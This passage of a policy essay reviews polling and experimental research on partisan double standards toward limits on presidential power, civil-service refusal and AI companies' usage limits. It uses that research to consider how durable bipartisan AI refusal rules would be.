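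Majorities in both surveys rejected fifteen of the sixteen breaches, all except governing by executive order. Most Americans, then, were not waiting for their own side to win before giving up on democracy, and the authors warn against that reading. The two surveys also sampled different people from an online marketplace for survey panels, so some of the change may reflect who still called themselves Republican in 2021.

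A swing of 10 to 14 points matters much less for rules that start with broad support. If 80% of a party's voters support a limit while their rivals govern, a comfortable majority would still support it after such a swing. If only 60% support it, that share could fall below half.

### When the next president gets a name

Most Americans support limits on presidents when a survey question doesn't name a particular president. For nearly a decade, the Pew Research Center has asked whether presidents should be freed from worrying so much about Congress and the courts, or whether that would be too risky. According to Voice of the People's *Americans Want To Rein In Presidential Power*, more than seven in ten have consistently called it too risky, including majorities of both parties, whichever party was in power. In February 2025, just after Trump returned to office, 66% of Republicans and 89% of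 Democrats gave that answer.

A poll from March 2024, more than seven months before the election, comes closer to a partisan veil. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 1,282 adults whether it would be good if the next president could act on important issues without the approval of Congress or the courts. Reason's *Americans Don't Want a Dictatorship, but They're Creating One Anyway* (2024) reports that 17% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans said it would be good. Support rose to 39% among Democrats if the winner was Biden, and to 57% among Republicans if it was Trump.

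So support for unchecked power roughly doubled in both parties when people could picture their own party's candidate using it. Many people must have had a likely winner in mind even when answering the general question, because both parties already had presumptive nominees. But this is still better evidence than most polls on the subject. AP-NORC's *Few adults like the idea of unilateral action by presidents* (2024) describes a sample from a probability-based panel, which the pollsters recruit at random instead of relying on people who sign up to take surveys.

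Even with Biden as the imagined winner, about six in ten Democrats did not endorse a president free of Congress and the courts, whereas most Republicans endorsed one when the winner was Trump.

### Officials who do not follow a lawful order

A refusal rule raises a somewhat different issue from presidential overreach, because someone who works for the president declines to carry out a lawful order. In March 2025, Scott Rasmussen's polling firm, RMG Research, asked 500 federal managers about almost exactly this case. It asked them to imagine that they headed an agency and that President Trump gave them an order that was legal but, in their view, bad policy, and to say whether they would follow it or do what they thought was best.

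O'Neil (2025), in *New Poll Shines Important Light on the Deep State Rising*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, reports that 80% of the managers who voted for Trump would follow the order. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris, 16% would follow it and 75% would not. O'Neil interprets these results as a sign that a deep state is taking shape.

The poll is weaker evidence of that than it looks. RMG counted as a "manager" any federal employee around Washington who earned at least $75,000, which includes many people who manage nobody. Doing "what you thought was best" could mean sabotage, but also arguing with the White House or resigning. Rasmussen also founded the Napolitan Institute, which commissioned the survey. The institute's press release, *The Resistance* (2025), presents the findings as confirmation that the administrative state is not neutral.

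RMG had asked the same question in December 2024, but reports of the earlier results differ. Napolitan News Service's *Federal Managers Are Evenly Divided* (2025) reports that 69% of Harris voters would ignore the order, while O'Neil's *DEEP STATE GEARING UP* (2025) reports 64%. With roughly 250 Harris voters in each sample, a rise from 64% to 75% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise from 69% to 75% could easily be. O'Neil's claim that officials grew more brazen once Trump took office therefore depends on which earlier figure is right.

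The larger problem is that nobody asked these managers about an order from Biden. The Trump voters among them might have ignored a Biden order just as readily, in which case the poll shows only one side of a double standard. They might instead believe in obeying any president.

Civil servants have a right to refuse illegal orders. Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders* cites the Follow the Rules Act, which Congress passed unanimously and Trump signed in 2017. The act is a small but encouraging precedent for refusal rules, because both parties protected refusal even though the law could hinder the sitting president's orders. But it does not protect the managers in RMG's question, who were asked about a lawful order.

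The public was less tolerant of refusal. In the December survey, 54% of "Main Street" voters said the president's subordinates should lose their jobs for refusing a lawful order, as did 74% of the Republican managers and 23% of the Democratic managers. RMG uses "Main Street" for voters who have no postgraduate degree, do not have a high income and do not live in a densely populated area.

RMG had asked a related question in March 2023, when Biden was president, without naming him. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2023), 54% said a president should be able to fire or discipline a senior official who fails to carry out his policy because of deeply held beliefs. In the same survey, 55% wanted special protections for senior officials who disagree with the president. At least 9% must have held both views, which are consistent if they think officials may disagree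 but must still do the work. Under that view, a model could warn an official that an order was unwise but would have to carry it out.

The two figures of 54% do not establish that the public applies one standard to Biden and Trump, because the surveys used different wording and polled different groups of voters. The total could also have stayed the same while Democrats and Republicans switched positions, and the 2023 results have no breakdown by party. No pollster appears to have asked the public an identical question about a defiant civil servant under presidents of both parties.

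### Generals as a substitute

The closest available comparison is a June 2019 survey of Americans about how far a president should defer to military officers on the use of force, which Krebs, Ralston and Rapport report in *No Right to Be Wrong*. With Trump in office, Republicans were less inclined to defer to officers, although one would expect them to trust officers more. Democrats wanted the military to act as a check on him.

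Krebs and Ralston surveyed the public again in the summer of 2021. In *A Deferential, Partisan Public and the Future of Democratic Civil-Military Relations*, published by the Modern War Institute, they report that about half of Americans thought military objections to a mission should always override the president's judgement. Democrats had become much less deferential to the military now that Biden was president, as would be expected if they were applying a double standard. Republicans had become only slightly more deferential, which surprised Krebs and Ralston.

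Their explanation is that Republicans had stopped seeing the generals as allies. Conservative politicians and commentators had spent a year attacking military leaders as "woke", especially General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Republicans in 2021 distrusted the president, but many also distrusted the people who might resist him.

*More Deferential but Also More Political* (Krebs and Ralston, 2021) repeated questions that another team had asked in 1998 and 1999, when Bill Clinton was president. Then, nearly 90% of Republicans thought it proper for the military to advocate publicly for policies it favoured. By 2021 that had dropped to 69%, while the share of Democrats who agreed fell only from 77.5% to 71%. A Democrat was president both times, so the party in the White House cannot account for the change.

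People seem to judge a refusal both by who gives the order and by whose side the refuser is on, which complicates setting AI refusal rules before anyone knows which party will govern. If a rule is written now but takes effect after the next election, people can't know who will be giving the orders. That doesn't help if half the country already sees the AI company as an opponent, and Trump's attack on Anthropic as "woke" invited people to see it the way his allies had taught them to see Milley. People would be less likely to judge a refusal this way if Congress had required it than if the company had chosen it.

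### A neutral civil service, before and after Trump's return

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns for better government, has asked the public the same questions about civil servants under both Biden and Trump. *Survey shows strong support* (2024), by the federal employees' union NTEU, reports that 90% of respondents agreed in 2024, under Biden, that civil servants should serve the people more than any individual president.

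In the same year, 87% of Republicans agreed that a nonpartisan civil service is important for a strong American democracy. By spring 2025, with Trump in office and firing officials in large numbers, that figure had fallen to 66%, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025). Much of this 21-point fall may come from people declining to answer rather than from a double standard. Government Executive's *Fewer Republicans view a nonpartisan civil service as essential, survey shows* (2025) reports that 19% of Republicans said they didn't know and only 15% disagreed. On other questions in the series, "don't know" answers had risen from 3% or less to around 15% in a year, and the Partnership raised the possibility that the way it reached independents contributed to the rise among them.

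More specific questions give firmer evidence, because Republicans moved to outright support on them. The share of Republicans who accepted that a president may staff any government job with supporters of his policies rose from 33% to 64%. The share who would let presidents fire any civil servant for any reason rose from 37% to 60%. These are large changes for one year, even though the survey sampled only 800 adults and each Republican figure could be off by about six points.

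Democratic support for a nonpartisan civil service did not rise when Trump returned. It was 88% in 2024, under Biden, and 81% in 2025. Support should have risen if Democrats valued neutral officials mainly as an obstacle to Trump, although at 88% it had little room to do so. Biden had also never asked Democrats to accept anything like Trump's changes, so the survey didn't test how they would respond to a Democratic purge. Part of the difference between the parties predates both presidencies. Pew Research Center (2025) describes a long-standing gap, with most Democrats confident in career federal employees and most Republicans not.

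Another reading, from the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan, is that many people have no settled view about how presidents should staff agencies and so borrow one from their party's leaders, as the political scientist Philip Converse argued decades ago. In *Trump has polarized how the public views politicization*, Moynihan points out that Republicans still supported a neutral civil service when Trump was only complaining about the "deep state", and changed their minds when he began to act.

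Cue-taking and a double standard predict the same drop in 2025, but they have different implications for a refusal rule. If voters take their cues from leaders, a rule could survive a change of president as long as the new president's party kept defending it, and could collapse within months if the new president attacked it. Voters' own sense of fairness would have little effect either way. It would then be more important to get leaders of both parties to commit publicly to the rule at the start, when they don't know who will govern.

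Republican agreement that a nonpartisan civil service matters recovered to 78% in spring 2026, according to Hitlin's *Steady Opposition* (2026), a report for the Partnership. Neither reading explains the recovery, because Trump was still president and had not softened. Hitlin suggests that the administration's attacks on civil servants may have backfired. However, he is openly hostile to the cuts, which he calls "haphazard", and a decline in "don't know" answers could account for some of the recovery.

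The recovery was also mostly in support for the general principle. Among people who supported the administration's changes, 82% agreed in 2026 that a nonpartisan civil service is important, yet as a group they also thought a president should be able to fill the workforce with people who share the president's views. Of the whole public, 38% still supported that power, according to Government Executive's *Most Americans think government workers are competent and should be nonpartisan* (2026). Someone can support both neutral officials and a president's right to appoint only allies, and not notice the conflict until a pollster or a president raises it.

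### Anthropic's limits in the polls

Polls about AI refusal show the same gap between what people support in principle and what they support in specific cases. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum and two days before Trump attacked the company. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even if the government wants to use them differently.

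Morning Consult then asked people to choose between letting AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and requiring companies to give the military full access for the sake of national security. Support for restrictions fell 15 points among Democrats, to 58%, and 22 points among Republicans, to 43%. Most of this fall has nothing to do with party, since support dropped by at least 15 points in both.

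Two weeks later, between March 8 and 12, Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters about the dispute itself. According to its report, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), the question presented Anthropic's rules against misuse and Hegseth's view that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

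| What people agreed with | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | Morning Consult | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment | Morning Consult | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits, even against the government's wishes | Morning Consult | 73% | 65% | 8 |
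| AI companies may restrict uses, instead of giving the military full access | Morning Consult | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is overreach (asked of people aware of the dispute) | Morning Consult | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| The government should not use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | Morning Consult | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Anthropic is right, and not Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 |

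The parties nearly agree on the substance of Anthropic's two limits. They begin to diverge when a company enforces a limit against the government, and diverge further when the government retaliates. This is a fairly good sign for a rule written by elected officials and a rather bad one for a rule written by a vendor, although neither poll asked about a statute. When Morning Consult asked whom people trust most to make decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%, while the military and AI companies got 14% each.

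In the last row, unlike the others, the parties moved in opposite directions. Greater downsides to refusing should reduce support for it in both parties, as they did in the trade-off question. But when Change Research mentioned Hegseth, Democratic support was 20 points higher than in the trade-off question and Republican support was 29 points lower, and the natural explanation is that respondents were taking sides.

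But these two polls cannot isolate the effect of naming Hegseth, because other things had also changed between them. By March, Trump had denounced Anthropic, the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, and the country was at war with Iran. More than half of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute on February 25, so many of them had probably first learned of it from Trump's post and formed an opinion by mid-March. The samples also differed, since Change Research interviewed registered voters and Morning Consult interviewed all adults.

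Change Research also asked, without mentioning Hegseth, what should happen if an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. In response, 42% said the company should decide, 23% favoured a compromise, and only 17% would let the military use the technology regardless. The write-up doesn't divide these answers by party. If it did, comparing them with the same voters' answers to the Hegseth question that week would make it much easier to tell whether people judge refusal by who is in office.

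Some Republicans' reasons had little to do with loyalty to Trump. One told the pollsters that a company with a government contract "[doesn't] get to dictate foreign policy", and compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids customers to use its forks right-handed. A person could apply that principle just as easily to a Democratic president.

A third poll found more resistance among Republicans to what the government wanted. Data for Progress surveyed 1,251 likely voters between March 6 and 8 for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against government surveillance. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), Demand Progress' press release, reports that 66% said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. Among Republicans, 52% agreed, a week after Trump had banned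 Anthropic. For military operations, 53% of voters opposed forcing companies to give unrestricted access, but the press release gives a separate figure only for independents. Because a campaign group chooses which numbers to publish, the missing Republican figure was probably less helpful to its case.

Even with that discount, the difference between surveillance and military operations is useful. Republicans can imagine themselves in a government database whoever is president, and many have long feared it, but fewer will ever see themselves as the target of an autonomous weapon. A ban on domestic surveillance may therefore keep more support among a governing party's own voters than a ban on autonomous weapons.

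### One president, so far

All of these AI polls took place while Donald Trump was president. They show that Democrats and Republicans disagree about Anthropic's refusal. This disagreement is consistent with a partisan double standard, but the polls do not measure one because nobody knows what the same people would say if a Democratic defence secretary made the same demand.

Democrats might be more wary of the Pentagon, and Republicans more willing to give the military what it asks for, no matter who is president. Krebs and Ralston found in 2021 that Republicans still trusted the armed forces more than Democrats did, even with Biden as commander-in-chief. A steady difference like that could easily produce the 15-point gap in the trade-off question, but probably not a 64-point gap by itself. Some double standard is the more likely explanation, because people's views on closing Congress and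 deferring to generals have changed depending on which party holds the presidency, but the size of that double standard is unknown.

Change Research could learn much more by repeating its March question under the next Democratic president, replacing only Hegseth with the new defence secretary. If Republicans then sided with the AI company and Democrats with the Pentagon, the double standard would be clear. If the gap only shrank, a refusal rule would have a core of voters in both parties whose 2026 answers did not depend on who was in office.

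## Experiments that hide or reveal which party a rule helps

Researchers can test for a double standard without waiting for a Democratic president. They can invent a government, tell a random half of their respondents which party runs it, and not tell the other half. Any difference between the halves, beyond chance, then comes from what they were told about the party, not from a war, a presidential post or a change in who answers surveys, all of which complicated the polls on Anthropic.

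Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran this kind of experiment on politicians as well as voters. His control group judged a proposal without knowing which party it would help, as behind the partisan veil that Flanders described. His treatment group learned that their own party would gain. Politicians are worth studying separately because they would pass or repeal a refusal rule. An older school of political science also expected them to behave better than voters, on the theory that people who have governed know their rivals can copy any tactic they use.

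### Four proposals from a majority in power

In each of Bram's scenarios, an imaginary majority wants to weaken the minority. State legislators read about a plan to replace the bipartisan committee that draws voting districts with one the governor appoints. They also read about a plan to vote on judges in groups, which would make it harder for the minority to object to any one of them. Local officials considered a switch from district to at-large elections, which would help the party in control keep its seats. They also considered a plan to enlarge the governing board and let the top official appoint the new members until the next election.

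The veiled versions mentioned only "legislators" or "officials" in control of the government, so people knew that the majority would gain but not whether it was their own party. The districting proposal is the most similar to an AI refusal rule, because the majority wants to remove an existing arrangement between the parties that limits the executive.

CivicPulse, a nonprofit survey organisation, recruited 486 local officials in May and June 2023. Bram emailed every state legislator with a public email address, and 308 replied. He also surveyed 1,012 members of the public, who judged all four proposals. In his analysis, he left out people who supported neither party and scored answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), with 0.5 as neutral.

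| Group | Support when the party is unknown | Support when own party gains | Difference | Share of own side expected to support it | Share of opponents expected to support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials | 0.33 | 0.50 | 17 points | 60% | 70% |
| State legislators | 0.34 | 0.46 | 12 points | just over half | 70% |
| Public | 0.44 | 0.56 | 11 points | 62% | 64% |

These differences are movements along the scale, not the share of people who changed sides, so 17% of local officials didn't necessarily switch. The average local official went from moderate opposition to neutrality, and the average voter from slight opposition to slight support. Politicians were no more even-handed than voters. Yet when Bram asked abstract questions in 2024, such as whether a majority has a duty to respect the minority's rights, local officials gave the approved answer more often than the public.

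In the column for the unknown party, the public's average was only 0.44, close to indifference, even though someone who might end up in the minority has good reason to oppose these proposals firmly. Hiding the party removed a reason to side with the majority, but it did not make people care much about protecting the minority, perhaps because a ten-minute survey about someone else's legislature gave them little to fear.

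Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in any of the three samples in how strongly they reacted to learning that their own party would gain. Among state legislators, though, Bram's regression implies a shift of 16 points for Democrats and 6.5 for Republicans, who were already more favourable behind the veil. This difference could be due to chance, or it could be real but the sample too small to detect it reliably.

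Local officials who called themselves very liberal or very conservative seemed a little more principled than moderates when they didn't know which party a rule would help, but they reacted more strongly to learning that their own party would gain. How politicians act under uncertainty may therefore be a poor guide to how they would act in office. The effect of learning that their party would gain also looked larger in closely contested counties, at about 19 points, and close to zero in the safest ones, although this pattern was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it complicates the earlier worry about one-party states. A party that is sure of winning has no selfish reason to sign a refusal rule, but it also gains less from rigging an election it would win anyway.

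Only 3.7% of the invited local officials finished the survey, and 5.4% of state legislators replied. A fifth of the legislators who replied came from New Hampshire, where Bram suspects members may have told each other about the survey, and none came from California. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the legislators who ignored the email might have reacted differently.

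A harder problem is that respondents in the treatment group learned both that their party would gain and that their party had made the proposal. Bram concedes that some respondents may trust their own side to propose sensible policies. The civil service surveys had the same ambiguity, because respondents would be expected to give the same answers whether they were following their leaders or applying a double standard.

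### What politicians expect from their opponents

Bram also asked politicians what share of each party in their own legislature or governing board would support such measures if that party held the majority. Local officials and state legislators both estimated that about 70% of their opponents would.

The 24-point gap between that 70% and the legislators' actual score of 0.46 means little, because the 70% is a share of people and the 0.46 is an average strength of support. Bram's better evidence is that most politicians opposed the proposals even when their own party would benefit. If so, 70% was too high, though these figures don't show by how much.

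It may have been less mistaken about votes than about opinions. Politicians also overestimated their colleagues' support, and Bram suggests that some go along with a bad bill to stay on good terms with its sponsors. A senator could oppose repealing a refusal rule in an anonymous survey and still vote for the repeal.

Such pessimism endangers any agreement between the parties. In the earlier calculation, a governing party that was certain its rival would scrap the rule had far more to gain from scrapping it now. Bram's results are consistent with this. Local officials who expected their opponents to back these measures supported them 22% more often themselves. However, he asked about opponents after showing the proposals, so some officials may have endorsed a power grab first and then thought worse of the other side to excuse it.

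If pessimism causes some of the support, that pessimism is easy to reduce. Bram cites an experiment in which state legislators became less willing to back antidemocratic policies after learning that the public opposed such policies. Before a vote on AI refusal rules, someone could survey members of both parties anonymously and publish the results. This would help only if the answers were better than each side feared.

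### When the other party gains

Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), unlike Bram, also tested proposals that would help people's opponents. In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, they gave Americans hypothetical scenarios in which their own party was either in or out of power, and asked about policies that erode democratic norms. Support was higher when people's own party governed, especially among strong partisans and those who felt threatened by the other party. They called this pattern "democratic hypocrisy".

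An early version, *Democratic Hypocrisy* (August 2020), appeared while Trump was in office. It reported that both parties showed the hypocrisy, but that Republicans approved of such policies more than Democrats did, whichever party held power. When the same three researchers later compared surveys taken under Trump and Biden, they found little average difference between the parties, so the Republicans' higher approval may have been partly due to the timing.

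Comparing only "in power" with "out of power" can't show whether voters relax their standards for their own side, tighten them for the other side, or do both. Petrova (2026) reports in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* that Paul Teas, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, separated these possibilities by adding a neutral version. His participants read that a violation helped their party, hurt it, or had no stated effect. Compared with the neutral version, people in both parties opposed violations less when they helped their party and more when they hurt it.

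Teas ran two studies, with 980 and 1,372 participants. In the first, Republicans were more tolerant than Democrats of limits on postal voting, even when the limits didn't help their party. The second used closed polling places and a president who labels a domestic group as terrorists to keep its members off the ballot, and there Republicans and Democrats responded almost identically. Teas attributes the difference to years of argument among politicians about postal ballots. By that reasoning, the AI limits Trump attacked in 2026 may already be discredited among Republicans, while supporters of both parties could still respond similarly to a refusal that no leader has yet denounced.

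Researchers disagree about the reasoning people use to excuse their own side. Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that citizens can avoid choosing between democracy and their preferred policies by adjusting their idea of what counts as democratic. In Teas's first study, however, Republicans called the violations that helped their party fair, but not more democratic. The difference affects how voters would object to a refusal rule. Those who think breaking the rule is fair will want it repealed, while those who have redefined the offence will say that the president's new database isn't surveillance and that the model should never have refused.

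### How many votes a violation costs

Disapproval in a survey hurts a politician only if it changes how people vote. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, tested whether it does with a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans in 2018. Each person made 16 choices between two fictional candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies, age, profession and other details varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting fewer polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying that a governor from the candidate's own party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

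Such a position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. In pairings that resembled real elections, where party and policy usually go together, the loss was only 3.5 points, so a candidate heading for 54% would still have won. 13.1% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over a violation if that meant voting for the other party.

Most of the same people had correctly rated these practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so they were not acting out of ignorance. They punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for these practices. Supporters of each party were harder on the other party's offenders than on their own, and the gap was about the same for both parties. Graham and Svolik conclude that Americans are neither fully principled nor purely self-serving.

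Voters reacted most to attacks on the press and the rule of law, and least to bans on rallies and to executives taking more power. Refusal rules exist mainly to stop executives taking more power, so a president who quietly rewrote them by executive order might lose fewer votes than one who defied a court that had upheld them.

A real event supports the laboratory result. On the eve of Montana's special congressional election in 2017, a candidate assaulted a journalist after many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared the postal votes with those cast on election day. Voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

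Bram later gave 502 local officials a harsher choice between pairs of imagined outcomes, which combined election results, changes to their own pay, and state laws ranging from a harmless recommendation to a ban on every opposing candidate in the state. Officials disliked the total ban, but their party winning the presidency and Congress had a much larger effect, making an outcome 57 percentage points more likely to be chosen. They chose outcomes that combined the total ban with that victory 65% of the time.

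That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the alternative on offer usually contained some other undemocratic law, and officials may have assumed that a court would strike down the ban within days. Still, it suggests that a governing party might give up a refusal rule without anyone favouring repeal, if members wanted something else in the same package more.

### The same regulation under Trump and Biden

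A government agency could also set a refusal rule, and people may then judge the rule by the president the agency works for. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, found a case unusually well suited to testing this. Under Trump, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed growers to spray citrus trees with antibiotics against a disease that was destroying their crops. When opponents challenged the policy in court under Biden, the agency defended it with the same scientific evidence.

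The researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats online. Two groups read about the risks critics had raised and then the EPA's reasons for thinking the practice safe. The text was identical except that one group read about the EPA under President Biden and saw his photograph, while the other read about the EPA under President Trump and saw his. In the Biden group, 28.6% wanted spraying to remain legal. In the Trump group, 21.1% did, which is 7.5 percentage points (26%) lower. The Trump group also trusted the agency's evaluation less.

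The effect on behaviour was smaller. Participants could split a $1 bonus with a nonpartisan group that opposed the spraying, and those in the Trump group gave about five cents more. Three days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey about groceries, the president's name had no overall effect on how much people would pay for orange juice.

The arguments about spraying also affected support more than the president's name did. In an earlier version of the paper, Burnitt and colleagues reported that 46.9% of a control group, who read neither the critics' warnings nor the agency's defence, wanted spraying to stay legal. Reading both sides lowered support by 18 points even under Biden, more than twice the effect of switching presidents.

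Still, any administration that issues AI rules will face the same loss of trust. Suppose a Democratic defence secretary replaced Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum with a sensible list of refusals. Many Republicans would probably trust the list less than if a Republican had issued it, and the next Republican secretary would then find support for scrapping it. Leaving the president out of the text wouldn't help for long, because journalists would mention the president anyway. Burnitt and colleagues searched American television transcripts from 2009 to 2024 and found that when programmes mentioned an agency's regulation, they named the presidential administration within the same 15 seconds 37% of the time.

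The 26% may not apply directly to AI. The researchers could not recruit enough Republicans, so nobody knows whether Republicans would mark down a Biden rule by as much. Some Democrats may distrust Trump's EPA in particular and would have given another Republican's EPA more credit. The citrus decision also permitted something risky, while a refusal rule restrains the government that issues it. Opponents might welcome that restraint, or suspect the president had left himself a loophole.

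Each group in this experiment heard about only one president, although both administrations had defended the policy. A third group told about both would have been useful. If support in that group had matched the Biden group's, an endorsement from both parties would look like an easy remedy for the discount.

### The missing experiment on AI refusal

Knowing who gains changes what politicians and voters in both parties support. It is less clear what happens when people accept a rule behind the veil and then learn that it binds their own side. In Bram's studies, nobody who judged a proposal behind the veil judged it again after learning the party, so the studies did not test whether people keep to their earlier judgment. A legislator who had publicly voted for a refusal rule might feel bound by it, or might find a reason why this case was different. Finding out requires going back to the same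 people, as *Democratic hypocrisy in practice* did with Polish voters before and after a change of government.

Most of the scenarios were also invented. *Democratic Transgressions Embedded in Reality* criticises research on tolerance of undemocratic behaviour in general for this, and Littvay and colleagues, who ran the 2022 experiment, make the same criticism. In an invented scenario, no party leaders press for a vote and no television hosts argue that the rule was always a trick. The double standard could easily be larger in real politics than in these surveys.

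None of these experiments involved an AI system or anyone refusing an order. Participants judged whether a majority may take more power, whereas a refusal rule determines what happens when an AI declines to help. The polls on generals suggest that people also judge who is refusing, so they may react differently when the refusal comes from a language model made by a company the president has attacked.

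An experiment on AI refusal would need to vary at least the president's party and the instruction. Respondents could read that a government AI system had refused an instruction from a Democratic president, a Republican president, or whoever takes office in January 2029. The last version is the partisan veil. The instruction could be to search the private messages of opposition candidates, to build files on citizens from location data that the government had lawfully bought, or to find veterans who had missed out on benefits. Respondents would say whether the system was right to refuse and whether Congress should keep the rule that made it refuse.

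The veterans' order is meant to identify people who like or dislike AI refusal in general, because almost nobody should want that order refused, whoever is president. For the other orders, the double standard is how much more people approve of refusal when the order comes from the other party's president than when it comes from their own. If that gap were 30 points for the location files and 5 for the candidates' messages, negotiators would know which limit to put in a bipartisan bill and which to leave for an ordinary political fight. The veiled version would show whether people who don't know who the president is answer more like a president's opponents or supporters.

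The wording should attribute the refusal to the same source throughout, preferably a statute that both parties voted for. It should also avoid naming Trump, since reactions to him would outweigh reactions to his party. A later version could attribute the same refusal to a company's policy or a president's executive order.

Three presidents and three orders make nine versions. By a standard calculation, detecting a 10-point difference between two versions four times out of five takes about 390 people per version, or about 3,500 in all, split evenly between the parties. Detecting a double standard that is 10 points larger for one order than for another would take about twice as many. Samples of this size are feasible for a survey of the public, since Burnitt and colleagues recruited more than 5,000 people for their survey about oranges. Politicians are much scarcer. Bram's 308 state legislators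 would give only 34 per version, so a study of legislators would have to use a single order, preferably the location files.

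## Experiments on whether people keep a rule once they know it binds them

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind ran five online studies with 2,508 people in Britain. Unlike Bram, they asked about a rule for an AI system and had the same people choose twice, once behind a veil of ignorance and once without it. The team included Gabriel, the philosopher who had called for fair principles for AI.

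### A harvest with an AI assistant

Each participant joined a group of four and harvested trees for a bonus of up to £1.50. The players were randomly assigned fields that ranged from sparse to thickly wooded. An AI assistant would also harvest trees, and the participant chose whether it would collect as many as possible, which meant working in the rich fields, or collect them for the players who started worst off. A control group knew their own fields when they chose. The rest chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they learned which fields they had. The other three players were computer programs, but in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

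Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. In Weidinger and colleagues' second study (890 people), the odds of making that choice were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. If half of the control group had chosen to help the worst-off, for example, about 72% of those behind the veil would have done so. The first study found a ratio of 9.3, but it had only 239 participants, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38.

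After the harvest, the software gave each person a new field at random and asked which principle they would want in another, hypothetical round. For some people, the new field meant that the other principle would now benefit them more. For example, someone who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had received the assistant's help on a poor field, might now have a rich one. In the second study, 66% of the people whose interests had changed kept their principle if they had first chosen it behind the veil, compared with 30% in the control group.

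This experiment is a reasonable small-scale model of a party that agrees to a refusal rule, is protected by it during a term in opposition, and then wins office. Choosing behind a veil of ignorance more than doubled the share of people who kept the rule. Yet about a third of those who had chosen behind the veil still dropped it for a bonus that would not actually be paid.

The gap between 66% and 30% probably exaggerates how much the veil changed people's minds. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 would help the worst-off whatever their own position, and that the other 70 look after themselves whenever they know theirs. In the control group, all 100 people start with poor fields and choose to help the worst-off because it benefits them. When they move to rich fields, only the 30 keep the principle, which matches the 30% in the study. Now suppose that 55 of 100 people behind the veil choose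 to help the worst-off, including the 30 who always would. If only those 30 keep the principle in rich fields, they are 55% of the people who chose it. So 25 of the 36 points between the two groups would appear even if the veil had changed nobody's mind. If 70 had chosen the principle behind the veil, the same reasoning would explain only 13 of the 36 points.

Interests flipped for 166 people in the control group but only 96 behind the veil, which suggests that most people who knew their field did pick the principle that favoured it.

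Sorting is less of a problem for someone drafting a refusal rule than for a psychologist. Whatever the mechanism, support among people who didn't know their position predicted later support better than support among people the rule was protecting at the time. The rule was protecting the 78% of Democrats who sided with Anthropic in March 2026. Many of them may, like the control group in the poor fields, stop supporting the rule once it no longer helps them.

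### Fairness or insurance

The veil did not make people more likely to keep the other principle, which was to choose the largest total harvest. Among people who chose that principle, had a rich field and then moved to a poor one, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 33% of the control group. So choosing in ignorance isn't enough by itself to make people keep their choice.

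People's reasons for their choice seem to have mattered. When Weidinger and colleagues asked for those reasons, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group did. Those who mentioned it were more likely to keep their choice, with odds 4.8 times higher in the second study. Attitudes to risk did far less to explain which principle people picked behind the veil.

These findings are a problem for the bargain described earlier, which the parties sign purely as insurance. If the experimental results carry over to politics, a rule signed only for that reason may have little support once the winning party no longer needs the protection. Party leaders who want the rule to last would do better to defend it to their own voters as fair, even if they signed it to protect themselves.

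The evidence on reasons is harder to interpret because participants explained their first choice after the harvest, just before the second question. Someone who had typed that he wanted to be fair to everyone would feel foolish switching a moment later. Writing the reason down may therefore have held some people to their first choice. If so, the result is still useful, because politicians can also put their reasons on record.

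Two smaller studies each changed one feature. In one, the researchers told 253 people that the other players were bots. The veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off, but it no longer had a detectable effect on whether they kept that choice. Perhaps people keep a rule partly out of regard for the others it affects, in which case partisans who despise their opponents will feel less bound. However, the sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

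In the other study, 235 people saw the usual bar charts of who would get what, but the principles were labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of being described in words. The veil of ignorance then had no clear effect on which principle people chose or whether they kept to their choice. The same might happen with a refusal rule presented to the public as a technical specification, since people need to understand what they are being fair about.

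### Working under the rule

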